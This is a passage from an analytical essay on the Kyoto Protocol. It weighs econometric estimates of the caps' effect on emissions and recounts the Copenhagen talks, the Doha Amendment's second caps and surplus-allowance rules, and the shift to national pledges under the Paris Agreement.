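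The synthetic control method is meant to fix this by building a better comparison. The economist Nada Maamoun explains it in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* with the example of a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of several uncapped countries that together resemble Germany in income, industry and population. Researchers choose the weights so that its emissions also track the real Germany's before the treaty. If the two then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect.

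Neither method can fully correct for the fact that countries chose whether to accept a cap. A government that already planned to cut emissions had less reason to refuse one.

### Estimates of 7 or 8 per cent

In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared average emissions before and after ratification in 40 countries, only 12 of which had no caps. Because countries chose whether to ratify, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which ones would, assuming that joining the court does not itself change emissions. They found that capped countries emitted about 8 per cent less carbon dioxide, according to Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso's *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (2015). Aichele and Felbermayr's data end in 2007, the year before the first commitment period began, so any effect must have come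 from governments acting early.

Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They counted a country as capped once it had ratified the Protocol with a binding target. A simple comparison gave an emissions reduction of 19 per cent. They then matched each capped country with an uncapped one whose economy, population and emissions were growing at similar rates, and the estimate fell to 10 per cent. Giving more weight to the most comparable countries lowered it to 7 per cent, the figure they trust most.

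They defend the comparison with a chart of high-income countries, in which capped and uncapped groups moved almost in parallel until the early 1990s and then diverged. But the divergence began years before any country had a Kyoto cap, which suggests that something else caused at least part of it. They acknowledge that rich countries might have made the same effort without the treaty.

Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success*, used a version of synthetic control that estimates one effect for all the capped countries together. Their emissions were about 7 per cent lower than in her scenario without the treaty. She argues that country-by-country studies miss this effect because the Protocol was a collective agreement. A simpler reason to pool the countries is that errors in individual comparisons partly cancel out.

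### Little effect, country by country

Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, found "very little evidence" that the caps reduced emissions. They built a separate synthetic control for each of the larger western emitters. The 2015 working paper covers fifteen countries up to 2010 and leaves out eastern Europe, where the economic collapse would hide any effect of the treaty.

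The researchers compared each capped country's emissions with two blends, one of uncapped countries and one of American states, which are richer and also had no caps. To judge whether a gap between a country and its blend was more than chance, they pretended that 19 uncapped places had received caps and measured the gaps there too. They counted a capped country's gap only if it was larger, relative to the blend's errors before the caps, than all 19 false ones.

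None of the fifteen capped countries showed a significant reduction in any year when compared with uncapped countries. When compared with American states, only Belgium did, by 12 per cent in 2005. Several countries seemed to emit more than they would have without a cap. The results barely changed when Almer and Winkler measured the effect from 1997 or 2004 instead of from ratification. The method could detect a large shock, since it showed Poland's emissions falling far below those of its synthetic version after 1989.

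Some of the blends seem implausible as stand-ins for real countries. Germany's is 82 per cent Washington, D.C., and 18 per cent Ohio, and Portugal's is entirely Nevada. Norway's is 71 per cent Nevada and 29 per cent Delaware, and by 2010 Norway appeared to be emitting 77 per cent more than it would have without a cap. The cap is unlikely to have caused that gap, and the financial crisis, which hit Nevada hard, is a more plausible explanation. However, Almer and Winkler repeated the analysis without Nevada and Delaware and still found almost no reductions.

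The test could also miss a modest effect. For many of the fifteen countries, the typical error before ratification was larger than 7 per cent, so the test might not distinguish a 7 per cent cut from random error. But random errors should fall in both directions, and on average these countries emitted slightly more than their synthetic versions.

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, uses the same pooled method as Maamoun's. Without further adjustments, the capped countries' emissions were lower by about 25 per cent of their 1990 level. The effect disappeared after adjusting for income and democracy, the two characteristics that best predicted which countries had accepted caps. This is good evidence that the raw gap mostly reflects what kind of country joined, but weaker evidence that the treaty did nothing. The margin of error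 runs from a reduction of about 16 per cent of 1990 emissions to an increase of about 18 per cent, so a true effect of 7 per cent is well within it.

### Ratifying without a cap

A recent study seems to support the more optimistic estimates. In *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) examined 197 countries from 1990 to 2020. Because countries ratified in different years, the researchers used a form of difference-in-differences that compares each country only with those that had not yet ratified. They report that Kyoto commitments lowered carbon dioxide emissions by about 9 per cent, but they find no clear effect for the second round of caps.

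However, the study treats ratification by any country as the event to be measured, even though only about one ratifying country in five had a cap. Its examples include China, Fiji and Afghanistan, which had none. It also states that every country in the sample ratified, although the United States never did.

The 9 per cent therefore cannot be the effect of Kyoto's caps, even though Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the difference between countries with and without commitments. It may reflect something ratification brought to developing countries, such as access to the Clean Development Mechanism, or other differences between early and late ratifiers. To isolate the effect of the caps, they would need a separate estimate for the countries that had them.

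The same problem weakens the result for the second round, because countries without caps could also ratify that amendment. Finding no clear effect across all ratifying countries does not show that the new caps failed in the few countries that accepted them.

### Numerical targets and legal force

De Silva and Tenreyro's study can help assess whether a target needs legal force. They compared Kyoto with the Copenhagen Accord, the non-binding text from the 2009 conference, under which some countries pledged a numerical target and others only listed actions. They used data on fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions from 186 countries between 1970 and 2018, and adjusted for income, population and urbanisation.

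Countries with Kyoto caps emitted 34 per cent less than the others, and countries that joined the Copenhagen Accord emitted 14 per cent less. Kyoto's targets were too loose to have caused a cut anywhere near 34 per cent. De Silva and Tenreyro explain that emissions elsewhere were rising steeply, and conclude that Kyoto mainly kept its members' emissions from growing as fast. Their conclusion assumes that members' emissions would otherwise have grown like those of the rest of the world, an assumption Almer and Winkler dispute.

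Having a numerical target went with a further reduction of about 10 per cent. This suggests that a number can matter even in a voluntary pledge, perhaps because outsiders can check it. It does not show that the number matters more than the legal duty. De Silva and Tenreyro say that joining the Accord with a target had an effect very similar to that of Kyoto, but the coefficients in their own table do not bear this out:

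Copenhagen Accord plus a numerical target: −0.129 − 0.103 = −0.232

Kyoto, with its targets included: −0.423

These figures are on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to reductions of about 21 and 34 per cent. The remaining gap might come from Kyoto's legal force or, equally, from its narrower and richer membership. The Accord's effect was no longer statistically clear when estimated year by year. Governments also chose whether to give a numerical target, and those already planning to cut emissions had the least reason to avoid one.

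### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Comparison | Data up to | Estimated effect of Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | Capped and uncapped countries, before and after ratification | 2007 | 8% lower |
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | Capped countries and matched uncapped ones | 2009 | 7% lower |
| Maamoun | Capped countries as a group and a synthetic group | 2012 | 7% lower |
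| Almer and Winkler | Fifteen western countries, each with its own synthetic version | 2010 | No lasting reduction |
| *Collective Reciprocity* | Capped countries as a group, adjusted for income and democracy | 2012 | None detectable |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Countries that had ratified and those that had not yet done so | 2020 | 9% lower, mostly among uncapped countries |
| De Silva and Tenreyro | Countries with and without Kyoto caps | 2018 | 34% lower |

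The estimated effect of the caps depends most on the choice of comparison group. Estimates are large when researchers compare capped countries with the rest of the world, where emissions were growing fast, and smaller when the comparison countries are more similar to the capped ones.

Emissions in Eastern Europe fell during the 1990s and most governments ratified around 2002, so average emissions were lower after ratification than before it, regardless of the treaty's effect. Almer and Winkler suspect that this explains part of the 7 to 10 per cent reduction that earlier studies found. How a study classifies Canada can also change the result. Maamoun counts it as a non-participant because it withdrew, which removes one of the worst performers from the capped group, while Almer and Winkler include it.

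On this evidence, it seems plausible that the caps reduced emissions in the capped countries by a few per cent, or not at all. A reduction much above 7 per cent is hard to believe, and even the 7 per cent figure assumes that rich democracies would not have made the same cuts without the caps.

### Leakage and world emissions

All of these estimates count emissions where they occur, so they can include emissions that only moved elsewhere as reductions. Carbon leakage is a rise in uncapped countries' emissions caused by the caps, for example when a factory moves abroad. If a steelworks that emits 5 million tonnes a year moves from a capped country to an uncapped one, emissions fall by that amount in the first country and rise by the same amount in the second. Difference-in-differences would show a gap of 10 million tonnes, although world emissions had not changed.

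Aichele and Felbermayr therefore also looked at carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything a country consumes, including its imports. They found that capped countries' domestic emissions fell but their footprints did not, because imports made up the difference. If they are right, the caps did little or nothing for the climate. But China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, shortly before most capped countries ratified, and the manufacturing that would have moved there without any treaty is hard to separate from leakage.

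By contrast, the Clean Development Mechanism paid for emission cuts in uncapped countries, which researchers use as the comparison group. If those cuts were real, they lowered that group's emissions and so hid some of the treaty's effect.

World emissions were 44 per cent higher in 2012 than in 1997, according to Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, mostly because of growth in developing countries. The Protocol never limited those countries' emissions, so the rise is not evidence that its members broke their promises, but it does show how little those promises could achieve. De Silva and Tenreyro calculate that countries with Kyoto caps produced about 24 per cent of world emissions in 2005. If the caps lowered those countries' emissions by 7 per cent and caused no leakage, they cut world emissions by a little under 2 per cent.

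## Negotiating a successor: from Bali to the collapse at Copenhagen

The first Kyoto caps expired at the end of 2012, and governments wanted a further agreement by the end of 2009 to leave time for ratification. They gave themselves two years to negotiate it. About 115 presidents and prime ministers came to Copenhagen for the last days of the talks. They produced a short political text with no binding caps, but the conference failed to adopt it.

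### Two tracks from Bali

Talks on new Kyoto caps began in Montreal in 2005. They covered only the industrialised countries that already had caps, which left out the United States. In Bali in December 2007, governments therefore opened a second set of talks under the 1992 Convention, which nearly every country had joined. Both sets of talks were due to finish at Copenhagen.

The UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan* set the terms for the second track. Developed countries would consider "commitments or actions", including emission targets, and ensure that their efforts were comparable. Developing countries would consider "actions", with technology and money from abroad. The plan called for "an agreed outcome" but left open whether that meant a treaty.

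Governments read these terms differently. Most developing countries saw a "firewall" between rich countries' commitments and their own actions, while the United States saw a bridge between the two, according to the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani (2010). The plan also required actions to be "measurable, reportable and verifiable". India argued that this applied to developing countries' actions only when others helped pay for them.

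### How the tracks blocked each other

Developing countries wanted to keep the Protocol because it did not cap their emissions and was the only treaty that capped those of developed countries. They asked for new Kyoto caps and a separate agreement under the Convention. China wanted developed countries to cut their emissions to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020.

The countries with Kyoto caps were reluctant to accept new ones while China and the United States, the two largest emitters, had none. The EU offered to cut its emissions 20 per cent by 2020, or 30 per cent if others made comparable efforts. It also wanted a broader treaty than Kyoto, and many developing countries saw this as a plan to abandon the Protocol.

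The United States would accept a binding agreement only if the binding parts applied "in a symmetrical manner to all major economies". *The Aftermath of Copenhagen* (Werksman and Herbertson, 2010) quotes this wording from an American submission of March 2010. China could promise to do less than the United States, but its promise had to have the same legal force. This was close to what the Senate had demanded in 1997. China and India refused binding limits on their own emissions.

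The capped countries were waiting for the United States and China to act, the United States was waiting for China, and China was waiting for new caps on rich countries. Neither negotiating track could resolve this alone, because the Kyoto talks could not bind the United States or China, and countries in the Convention talks could not agree on whether to write a treaty at all.

By June 2009 the Convention track had a draft of nearly 200 pages. It contained thousands of brackets marking points of disagreement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). That autumn the Danish hosts and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, began to play down the chances of a treaty.

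### The American and Chinese offers

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a climate bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020 and put a charge on imports from countries without similar limits. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, which had not voted on it by December. *Copenhagen and the Consequences* describes this delay as a blow to Denmark's hopes for a binding treaty.

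President Barack Obama took the 17 per cent figure to Copenhagen. Relative to 1990 levels, it was a cut of about 4 per cent, less than the 7 per cent that the United States had accepted at Kyoto for a much earlier date.

China offered to reduce its carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP, by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. This would not have capped its emissions. If the economy grew by 8 per cent a year, it would be 3.17 times as large after fifteen years, and emissions could change as follows:

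with a 40 per cent cut in intensity: 3.17 × 0.60 = 1.90 times the 2005 level

with a 45 per cent cut in intensity: 3.17 × 0.55 = 1.74 times the 2005 level

China could therefore keep its promise while its emissions rose by 74 to 90 per cent. Keeping it could still require real effort, because emissions might otherwise have grown faster.

### The first ten days

The conference opened on 7 December with the Danish minister Connie Hedegaard as president. On the second day the Guardian published a leaked draft agreement that Denmark had shown to selected governments. According to press reports, the draft would have abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, given the World Bank control of climate funds and set a year by which developing countries' emissions had to peak. *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle* (Lin and Buhi, 2010) describes the angry reaction from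 developing countries. The head of the climate secretariat, Yvo de Boer, said the draft was only an informal paper for consultation.

On 9 December, developing countries split over whether to write a new treaty. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, asked for formal talks on a second protocol alongside Kyoto. Other small islands and several African countries supported the request, but China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it. Tuvalu proposed suspending the conference until governments settled the matter, but they never settled it.

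The following Monday, African and other poor countries called for a halt to everything except the talks on new Kyoto caps. They complained that ministers were discussing only Convention issues in their informal meetings. Negotiators from rich countries accused them of using procedure to block progress.

The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over as president on 16 December, when the leaders' part of the conference began. That morning Denmark announced that it would put forward two compromise texts. Many governments refused to work from anything but the drafts they had spent two years writing. A session planned for 1 p.m. began at 10 p.m., and the next day Denmark agreed to work from those drafts.

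By then some leaders had arrived. On 17 December the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said the United States would support raising 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020 if China and other large economies let outsiders check what they were doing about emissions. Small groups worked on the drafts through the night, but most had made little progress by three in the morning.

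### The closed meetings on 18 December

Obama arrived on Friday morning, the last scheduled day. Rasmussen had gathered the leaders or ministers of about 25 countries to write a new, much shorter text. The Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, sent a deputy to a meeting with Obama and other leaders. American and European officials took this as a snub, but Wen later said nobody had formally invited him.

That evening Obama joined a meeting of the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China, known as the BASIC group. American officials said he had walked in uninvited. A Brazilian negotiator remembered him coming in but did not confirm that he was uninvited. The five countries agreed on the final terms, including a compromise on how outsiders could examine China's actions. None of the five had a Kyoto target to meet, and no European leader took part in the drafting, as World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen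 ends in disappointment* (2009) pointed out.

Obama announced the deal to the press and left for Washington. Many delegates first read about it on the internet, because they had not yet seen an official text.

### The final plenary

Rasmussen presented the Copenhagen Accord to the full conference at 3 a.m. on Saturday and gave governments an hour to read it. Tuvalu objected that leaders had announced a deal before the conference had considered it. Its delegate also rejected the money on offer, saying that "our future is not for sale". Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua attacked the closed negotiations, and Sudan called the promised funds a bribe.

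Most governments wanted to adopt the Accord. Grenada supported it on behalf of the small island states, Lesotho for the least developed countries and Algeria for the African Group. The United Kingdom suggested adopting it and recording the names of the countries that disagreed. Rasmussen replied that the UN's practice of deciding by consensus did not allow this.

He suspended the session shortly after eight. Ban Ki-moon helped broker a compromise on the conference floor, and at 10:35 a vice-president from the Bahamas proposed that the conference simply "takes note" of the Accord. Nobody objected, and countries that supported the Accord could add their names later. The climate secretariat afterwards confirmed that the Accord had no legal standing in the UN climate process, even for countries that signed up to it.

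### What the Accord contained

In the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), the supporting governments recognised "the scientific view" that the rise in global temperature should stay below 2 degrees Celsius, but they did not specify a baseline for measuring the rise. They also did not set a global limit on emissions or a year in which emissions should peak. They promised a review by 2015 that would consider the 1.5-degree limit the small island states had wanted.

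Countries had until 31 January 2010 to list what they intended to do. The rules for industrialised and developing countries differed, though by much less than under Kyoto.

| | Annex I countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| What they list | An emissions target for 2020, with a base year of their own choice | Actions of their own choice; voluntary for the poorest countries and small islands |
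| Wording | "commit to implement" | "will implement" |
| Checking of actions they fund themselves | International rules for measuring, reporting and verification | National checks, a report every two years, then "international consultations and analysis" |
| Checking of actions funded from abroad | Not applicable | International verification |

Nobody had yet defined "international consultations and analysis". The Accord required only clear guidelines that respected national sovereignty. China could therefore say that it had refused outside verification, and the United States could say that China had accepted some scrutiny.

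Developed countries together promised an amount "approaching" 30 billion dollars for 2010 to 2012. They also set a goal of raising 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 from public and private sources, provided that developing countries took meaningful action and were open about it. The Accord did not set each country's share. It called for a Green Climate Fund to handle much of the money, but only a formal decision of the conference could create the fund, and the conference had not adopted the Accord.

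Werksman and Herbertson call the Accord politically binding, meaning a country that broke its pledge might face public criticism, diplomatic pressure or a loss of aid. By the January deadline, 95 countries had responded, 65 of them with targets or actions. Even if countries carried out their pledges in full, the world was not on course to keep warming below 2 degrees.

### Danish chairing and the consensus rule

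Denmark made serious mistakes. The leaked draft damaged trust in the first week, and the dispute over Denmark's compromise texts took up a day of the second. Rajamani also criticises the choice of countries for the final talks. Denmark left out the Bolivarian Alliance, a left-wing group that included Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua, probably because its members might have prevented a deal. Those members then helped block the deal in the plenary. But inviting them might not have helped, since Sudan was included and still opposed the text.

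Some delegates defended the Danish approach. The official drafts were too long and full of disagreements for any president to negotiate from, so rejecting a Danish compromise meant the leaders had to start almost from scratch.

A few countries could block the Accord because governments had never agreed on a voting rule for the Convention's conferences, so decisions required consensus. On the first day, Papua New Guinea had proposed deciding by a two-thirds majority. The Accord would almost certainly have passed under that rule, since the American delegate counted only "five or six" opponents.

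The leaders had left binding caps out of the Accord before the plenary began, so these problems explain only why the conference did not adopt it. A two-thirds vote could not have imposed binding caps, since a treaty binds a state only after that state ratifies it.

### China's refusal

Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, accused China of trying to "hijack" the conference. There is good evidence that China weakened the text. An early draft included a call for governments to turn their pledges into a legal agreement at the next conference. Werksman and Herbertson report that negotiators removed this call because China would not consider binding commitments and the United States would not be bound without China. India and Saudi Arabia also wanted to remove the deadline for a treaty, according to press reports cited by Lin and Buhi.

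China even opposed a promise by developed countries to cut their own emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. This seems strange until one combines it with another proposal, a 50 per cent cut for the whole world. Suppose that rich and developing countries each emit 50 units at the start:

world total in 2050: 100 × 0.50 = 50

rich countries' share: 50 × 0.20 = 10

left for developing countries: 50 − 10 = 40

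Developing countries would have to cut their emissions by 20 per cent even though nobody had given them a target. Chinese officials worried that others would later use a global goal to demand steep cuts from China, which had far lower emissions per head than the United States and was still trying to bring many people out of poverty.

China's refusal to accept a binding cap was enough to prevent a treaty with binding limits for all major economies. But it does not fully explain why developed countries did not accept new Kyoto caps. China wanted them to, and they could have done so without a Chinese cap, as they had in 1997, but this time they were unwilling.

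### Obama's weakness at home

Obama had little to offer China in return for concessions. Without a climate law, he could not credibly promise more than the House had approved, and even that depended on the Senate. A treaty with a binding American cap would also have needed the votes of 67 senators, who would probably have insisted on binding limits for China.

This weakness affected other countries' offers too. Canada tied its pledge to whatever target the United States put into law. Sweden's environment minister, speaking for the EU, said in the second week that Europe still expected the United States and China to raise their offers before it did more.

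If the Senate had passed the bill in time, the American target would have been more credible, and the EU might have offered its 30 per cent cut. But an American climate law would not have removed the demand that China be bound in the same way, and the import charges in the House bill could have made China less willing to cooperate. The Senate abandoned the bill in July 2010.

### Broken promises to developing countries

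Chinese negotiators blamed the developed countries for retreating from their earlier promises. The 1992 Convention committed rich countries to help pay for climate action in poor ones. Under Kyoto they had promised to cut emissions first, but the United States had refused to ratify and Canada was far above its cap. Many developing countries therefore suspected that a single new treaty would weaken rich countries' duties and create new ones for them, and the leaked Danish draft seemed to confirm this.

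The money on offer did not remove the suspicion. The $30 billion offered over three years was about $10 billion a year for the whole developing world, while one proposal from developing countries was for $400 billion a year. Nobody could tell how much of the later $100 billion would come from governments and how much from private investors.

This explains the conflict over procedure and Kyoto's future better than it explains the lack of caps. Groups representing many of the poorest and most vulnerable countries supported the Accord despite their complaints. China was not asking for American money for itself, and the chief American negotiator had ruled out giving it any, so a larger offer would probably not have persuaded China to accept a cap.

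### A design that could not hold the largest emitters

The remaining explanation is that no chair could have produced a binding successor on the Kyoto model. In 2009 China rejected any binding cap, and the United States rejected one that did not also bind China. The two-track talks kept Kyoto's division between capped and uncapped countries, which was one of the main points in dispute.

The American legal scholar Daniel Bodansky doubted that anyone could have got much more at Copenhagen. In *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky, 2010), he argued that if world leaders could not agree on stronger terms in person and under intense public attention, less senior negotiators were unlikely to do so soon. He thought the Accord might be the "high-water mark" of climate cooperation for some time. In *The International Climate Change Regime* (Bodansky, 2010), he rejected poor chairing as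 the main cause of the outcome and advised governments to work through other forums as well.

Bodansky also considered the Accord a possible breakthrough. Large developing countries had agreed for the first time to list their pledges in an international document and to let others examine their progress. By 10 February 2010, countries responsible for more than 80 per cent of world emissions had submitted plans or expressed support. Kyoto had never limited emissions from most of the largest of these countries.

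One weakness in his argument is that the leaders wrote the Accord in about a day. With a better draft, they might have settled more of the details, such as how to run the new fund. His argument is stronger on binding caps, because the United States and China had spent two years explaining what they would not accept, and neither changed its position when its leader arrived.

This explanation overlaps with the ones about China and the United States, because a treaty design fails only if some countries reject it. Under this explanation, their refusals were also predictable, and negotiators had no agreed alternative to a binding cap until the last night. A treaty on common policies or technical standards might have attracted both countries, but nobody seriously tested one at Copenhagen.

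### Cancún as a test

The next annual conference, in Cancún in December 2010, helps show how much the chairing mattered. Its president, the Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, promised there would be no secret Mexican text, held open meetings for all countries and had ministers consult in small groups that reported back to everyone. When she presented a compromise on the last night, most delegates applauded it.

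Bolivia objected to the end. Espinosa ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto, noted Bolivia's objection and declared the text adopted. Governments had still not agreed on a voting rule, so adoption depended on the chair's judgement and the support she had built. She also had an easier task than Rasmussen because she faced one determined opponent instead of five or six.

The Cancún Agreements contained much the same terms as the Accord. Governments adopted the 2-degree goal, now measured from pre-industrial levels, and repeated the promises of 30 billion and 100 billion dollars. They formally created the Green Climate Fund, brought countries' pledges into the UN process, and agreed to the "international consultations and analysis" of developing countries' actions. But they set no binding caps for any country and postponed the decision on a second Kyoto round. A year later, a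 UNFCCC decision still referred to developed countries' "commitments or actions", the same wording as in Bali.

Better chairing therefore seems to have been enough to get these terms adopted, but not to produce caps. The comparison is imperfect because leaders had already negotiated most of the content at Copenhagen, governments had had a year to get used to it, and hardly anyone expected a treaty from Cancún. These advantages make it harder to measure Espinosa's contribution, but they also strengthen the evidence that better chairing was not enough to produce caps, since Cancún produced none even with them.

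Cancún is less helpful for deciding among the other explanations. China still refused a binding limit, and the United States still wanted equal legal treatment. Obama's position at home had weakened, because the Senate had dropped the climate bill and the Republicans had just won control of the House. Developing countries had secured their fund but received little of the promised money, so the conference could not show what would happen if rich countries kept their promises. Early in the conference, Japan announced that it would not accept a second Kyoto cap under any conditions, because the Protocol still placed no limits on China or the United States.

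## Extending the caps after Copenhagen, and replacing them with national pledges

Kyoto's first caps expired at the end of 2012, and nothing in the treaty extended them. Governments had to start considering further caps at least seven years before then, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 November* (2012), but they did not have to agree on any. Each country had to consent in writing to its new cap. Governments then had to adopt the caps as an amendment, which three-quarters of the Protocol's parties had to accept.

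This made a second cap much easier to refuse than the first. A country had to withdraw from the treaty to escape its first cap, as Canada did, but it could decline a second and remain a party with a vote on the rules for everyone else.

### Who took new caps at Doha

Governments agreed in Durban in December 2011 to a second commitment period. A year later in Doha, they adopted the Doha Amendment, which set the period from 2013 to 2020 and listed caps for 37 countries and the European Union. The figures below, from UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), are percentages of base-year emissions, normally those of 1990.

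| Party | First cap, 2008–2012 | Second cap, 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, its members, Croatia and Iceland, jointly | 92 for the EU | 80 |
| Norway | 101 | 84 |
| Switzerland | 92 | 84.2 |
| Liechtenstein | 92 | 84 |
| Monaco | 92 | 78 |
| Australia | 108 | 99.5 |
| Ukraine | 100 | 76 |
| Belarus | None in force | 88 |
| Kazakhstan | None | 95 |

Every country on the list except Australia and Kazakhstan was in Europe. I4CE's *The Doha conference* (2012) put the 37 countries' share of world emissions at 14 per cent, and C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Doha* (2012) put it at barely 15. Countries with first-period caps had produced about 24 per cent of world emissions in 2005.

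Japan and Russia had refused second-round caps in writing in December 2010, during the Cancún conference. Both saw little point in a round that did not limit the largest emitters. New Zealand waited until November 2012, when its climate minister, Tim Groser, said the country would align itself with the economies that produced most of the world's emissions, which were making pledges under the 1992 Convention. New Zealand stayed in the Protocol and set itself a target under the Convention for the same eight years as the second round.

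The one direct disadvantage of refusing a second cap was that a country could not trade allowances and credits for the second period. This mattered mainly to countries that wanted to sell, because a country without a cap has no need to buy any.

The countries that accepted caps could have accepted deeper cuts. The EU repeated its conditional offer of a 30 per cent cut, which had achieved nothing at Copenhagen, and Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein attached similar conditions to their own higher offers. By then fewer countries were left to meet the conditions. Governments also agreed that every capped country would review its cap by 2014, with the aim of a joint cut of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, but each country could choose whether to change its cap.

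### What happened to the surplus allowances

The formerly communist countries ended the first period with billions of tonnes of unused allowances. If they could have sold them freely in the second, the new caps would have had little effect. Governments let countries keep their surplus but made it hard to use:

- A country with a second cap put its unused allowances into a reserve account. It could draw on them only if its emissions exceeded its new cap.
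- It could buy allowances from other countries' reserves, but only up to 2 per cent of its own first-period assigned amount.
- If its new cap was higher than its average emissions in 2008 to 2010, it had to cancel the difference, so that the new caps did not create more hot air.

The two invented countries from the earlier example show how this worked. Country B, the growing western economy, had a first-period assigned amount of 940 million tonnes and bought 70 million from Country A. Under the Doha rules, the most it could buy from Country A's reserve was:

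940 × 0.02 = 18.8 million tonnes

Country A emitted 200 million tonnes in 1990 and now emits 140 million a year. Suppose it accepts a second cap of 76 per cent, as Ukraine did:

assigned amount: 200 × 0.76 × 8 = 1,216

current emissions over eight years: 140 × 8 = 1,120

allowances to cancel: 1,216 − 1,120 = 96

In a footnote to its cap, Ukraine rejected any cancellation or limit on the use of "this legitimately acquired sovereign property". Victor had warned in 2001 that governments would come to treat allowances as property. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected to the package in the closing session, but the conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, gavelled it through anyway.

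The likely buyers made the surplus close to worthless. Australia, the EU, Japan, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland all said they would not buy any, according to Wild Singapore News' *Factbox* (2012). Russia had by far the largest surplus, about 5.4 billion tonnes, but none of it could be used because Russia had refused a second cap. That refusal shrank the treaty but also removed the biggest threat to the remaining caps. Developing countries had wanted governments to cancel whatever was left in 2020, and Carbon Market Watch's *Analysis COP-18* (2012) criticised the decision for not settling whether this would happen.

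Even with these rules, the expected effect was modest. Chen, Gütschow and colleagues estimated in *Impact of the Doha outcome on surplus emission allowances* that developed countries' emissions could end up 10 to 11 per cent below 1990 levels. That was only 4 to 5 percentage points lower than without the new caps, and far short of a 25 to 40 per cent cut.

### In force on the last day

The amendment needed acceptance by 144 of the Protocol's 192 parties, not counting the EU. Unlike in 1997, the size of a country's emissions did not matter, so no large emitter had a veto. But even if all 37 capped countries accepted, at least 107 countries without caps also had to accept, and they had little reason to hurry.

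Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reported that Nigeria became the 144th country to accept the Doha Amendment on Friday 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline. The amendment could not take effect until 90 days later. The official notice, the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), gives the date as 31 December 2020, the day the commitment period ended.

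The second caps were not in force as treaty law for almost eight years. Governments had foreseen the delay, so under the Doha decision countries could apply the amendment provisionally, and those that did not would carry out their commitments in line with their national laws. The EU already had laws for its 2020 target, so it did not depend on the amendment. A country without such laws could easily have used the delay as an excuse not to act.

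### What the 22 per cent figure leaves out

The climate secretariat finished reviewing the second period in June 2024. The participating developed countries' emissions had averaged 22 per cent below 1990 levels, according to UNFCCC's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024). The EU averaged 23 per cent below, better than its cap required. Ten countries had cut their emissions by more than 30 per cent, while seven had increased them.

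The figure covers only countries that took part, so it excludes the United States, Canada, Japan, Russia, New Zealand and all developing countries. A treaty's average tends to improve when its reluctant members leave, whatever the remaining members do.

Because the baseline is 1990, the 22 per cent figure also includes the effects of changes made before the second period, such as the collapse of communist industry and Britain's switch from coal to gas. EU emissions had already fallen by nearly a fifth by 2012, before the period began. The average includes 2020, when the pandemic cut emissions worldwide, and makes no allowance for carbon leakage. The figure is therefore a poor measure of what the caps achieved, though a good measure of whether these countries kept their promises.

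### From Durban to Paris

In Durban, the EU agreed to a second Kyoto period on the condition that other countries start negotiating a broader agreement. Governments opened talks on "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". The talks were to finish by 2015, and the result was to take effect from 2020. The option of "an agreed outcome with legal force" was a late compromise, mainly to satisfy India, which did not want to commit to a treaty.

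Unlike the Berlin Mandate of 1995, the Durban text called for an agreement "applicable to all Parties" and exempted none of them. It did not say that all Parties would have the same kind of duty, or that the agreement would include caps.

Governments settled on pledges two years later in Warsaw, where they invited every country to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution". They deliberately chose "contribution" over "commitment" to leave the legal status of the pledges open. The United States and China had blocked each other for years over binding limits, but by November 2014 neither was asking the other for one, and they announced their targets together. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025, and China's would peak around 2030.

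By the time leaders met in Paris in December 2015, most countries had already submitted a pledge, so negotiators had to agree on rules for the pledges instead of bargaining over numbers as they had at Kyoto.

### Which Paris duties are binding

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, and some of its provisions bind its members. The number in a country's pledge does not.

| What a country is asked to do | Is it legally binding? |
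|---|---|
| Submit a pledge, and a new one every five years | Yes |
| Take domestic measures "with the aim of" achieving the pledge | Yes, but only as a duty to make an effort |
| Actually reach the target | No |
| Report its emissions and its progress | Yes, with flexibility for poorer countries |
| Adopt an economy-wide emissions target, if it is a developed country | No, it "should" |
| Give money to developing countries, if it is a developed country | Yes, but the treaty sets no amount for any country |

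The phrase "with the aim of" also appeared in the 1992 Convention's soft goal of returning to 1990 levels. The rich countries' duty on targets was therefore closer to the one they had accepted in 1992 than to the one under Kyoto. The new duties, which applied to every country, were to submit a pledge, keep updating it and let others examine its progress.

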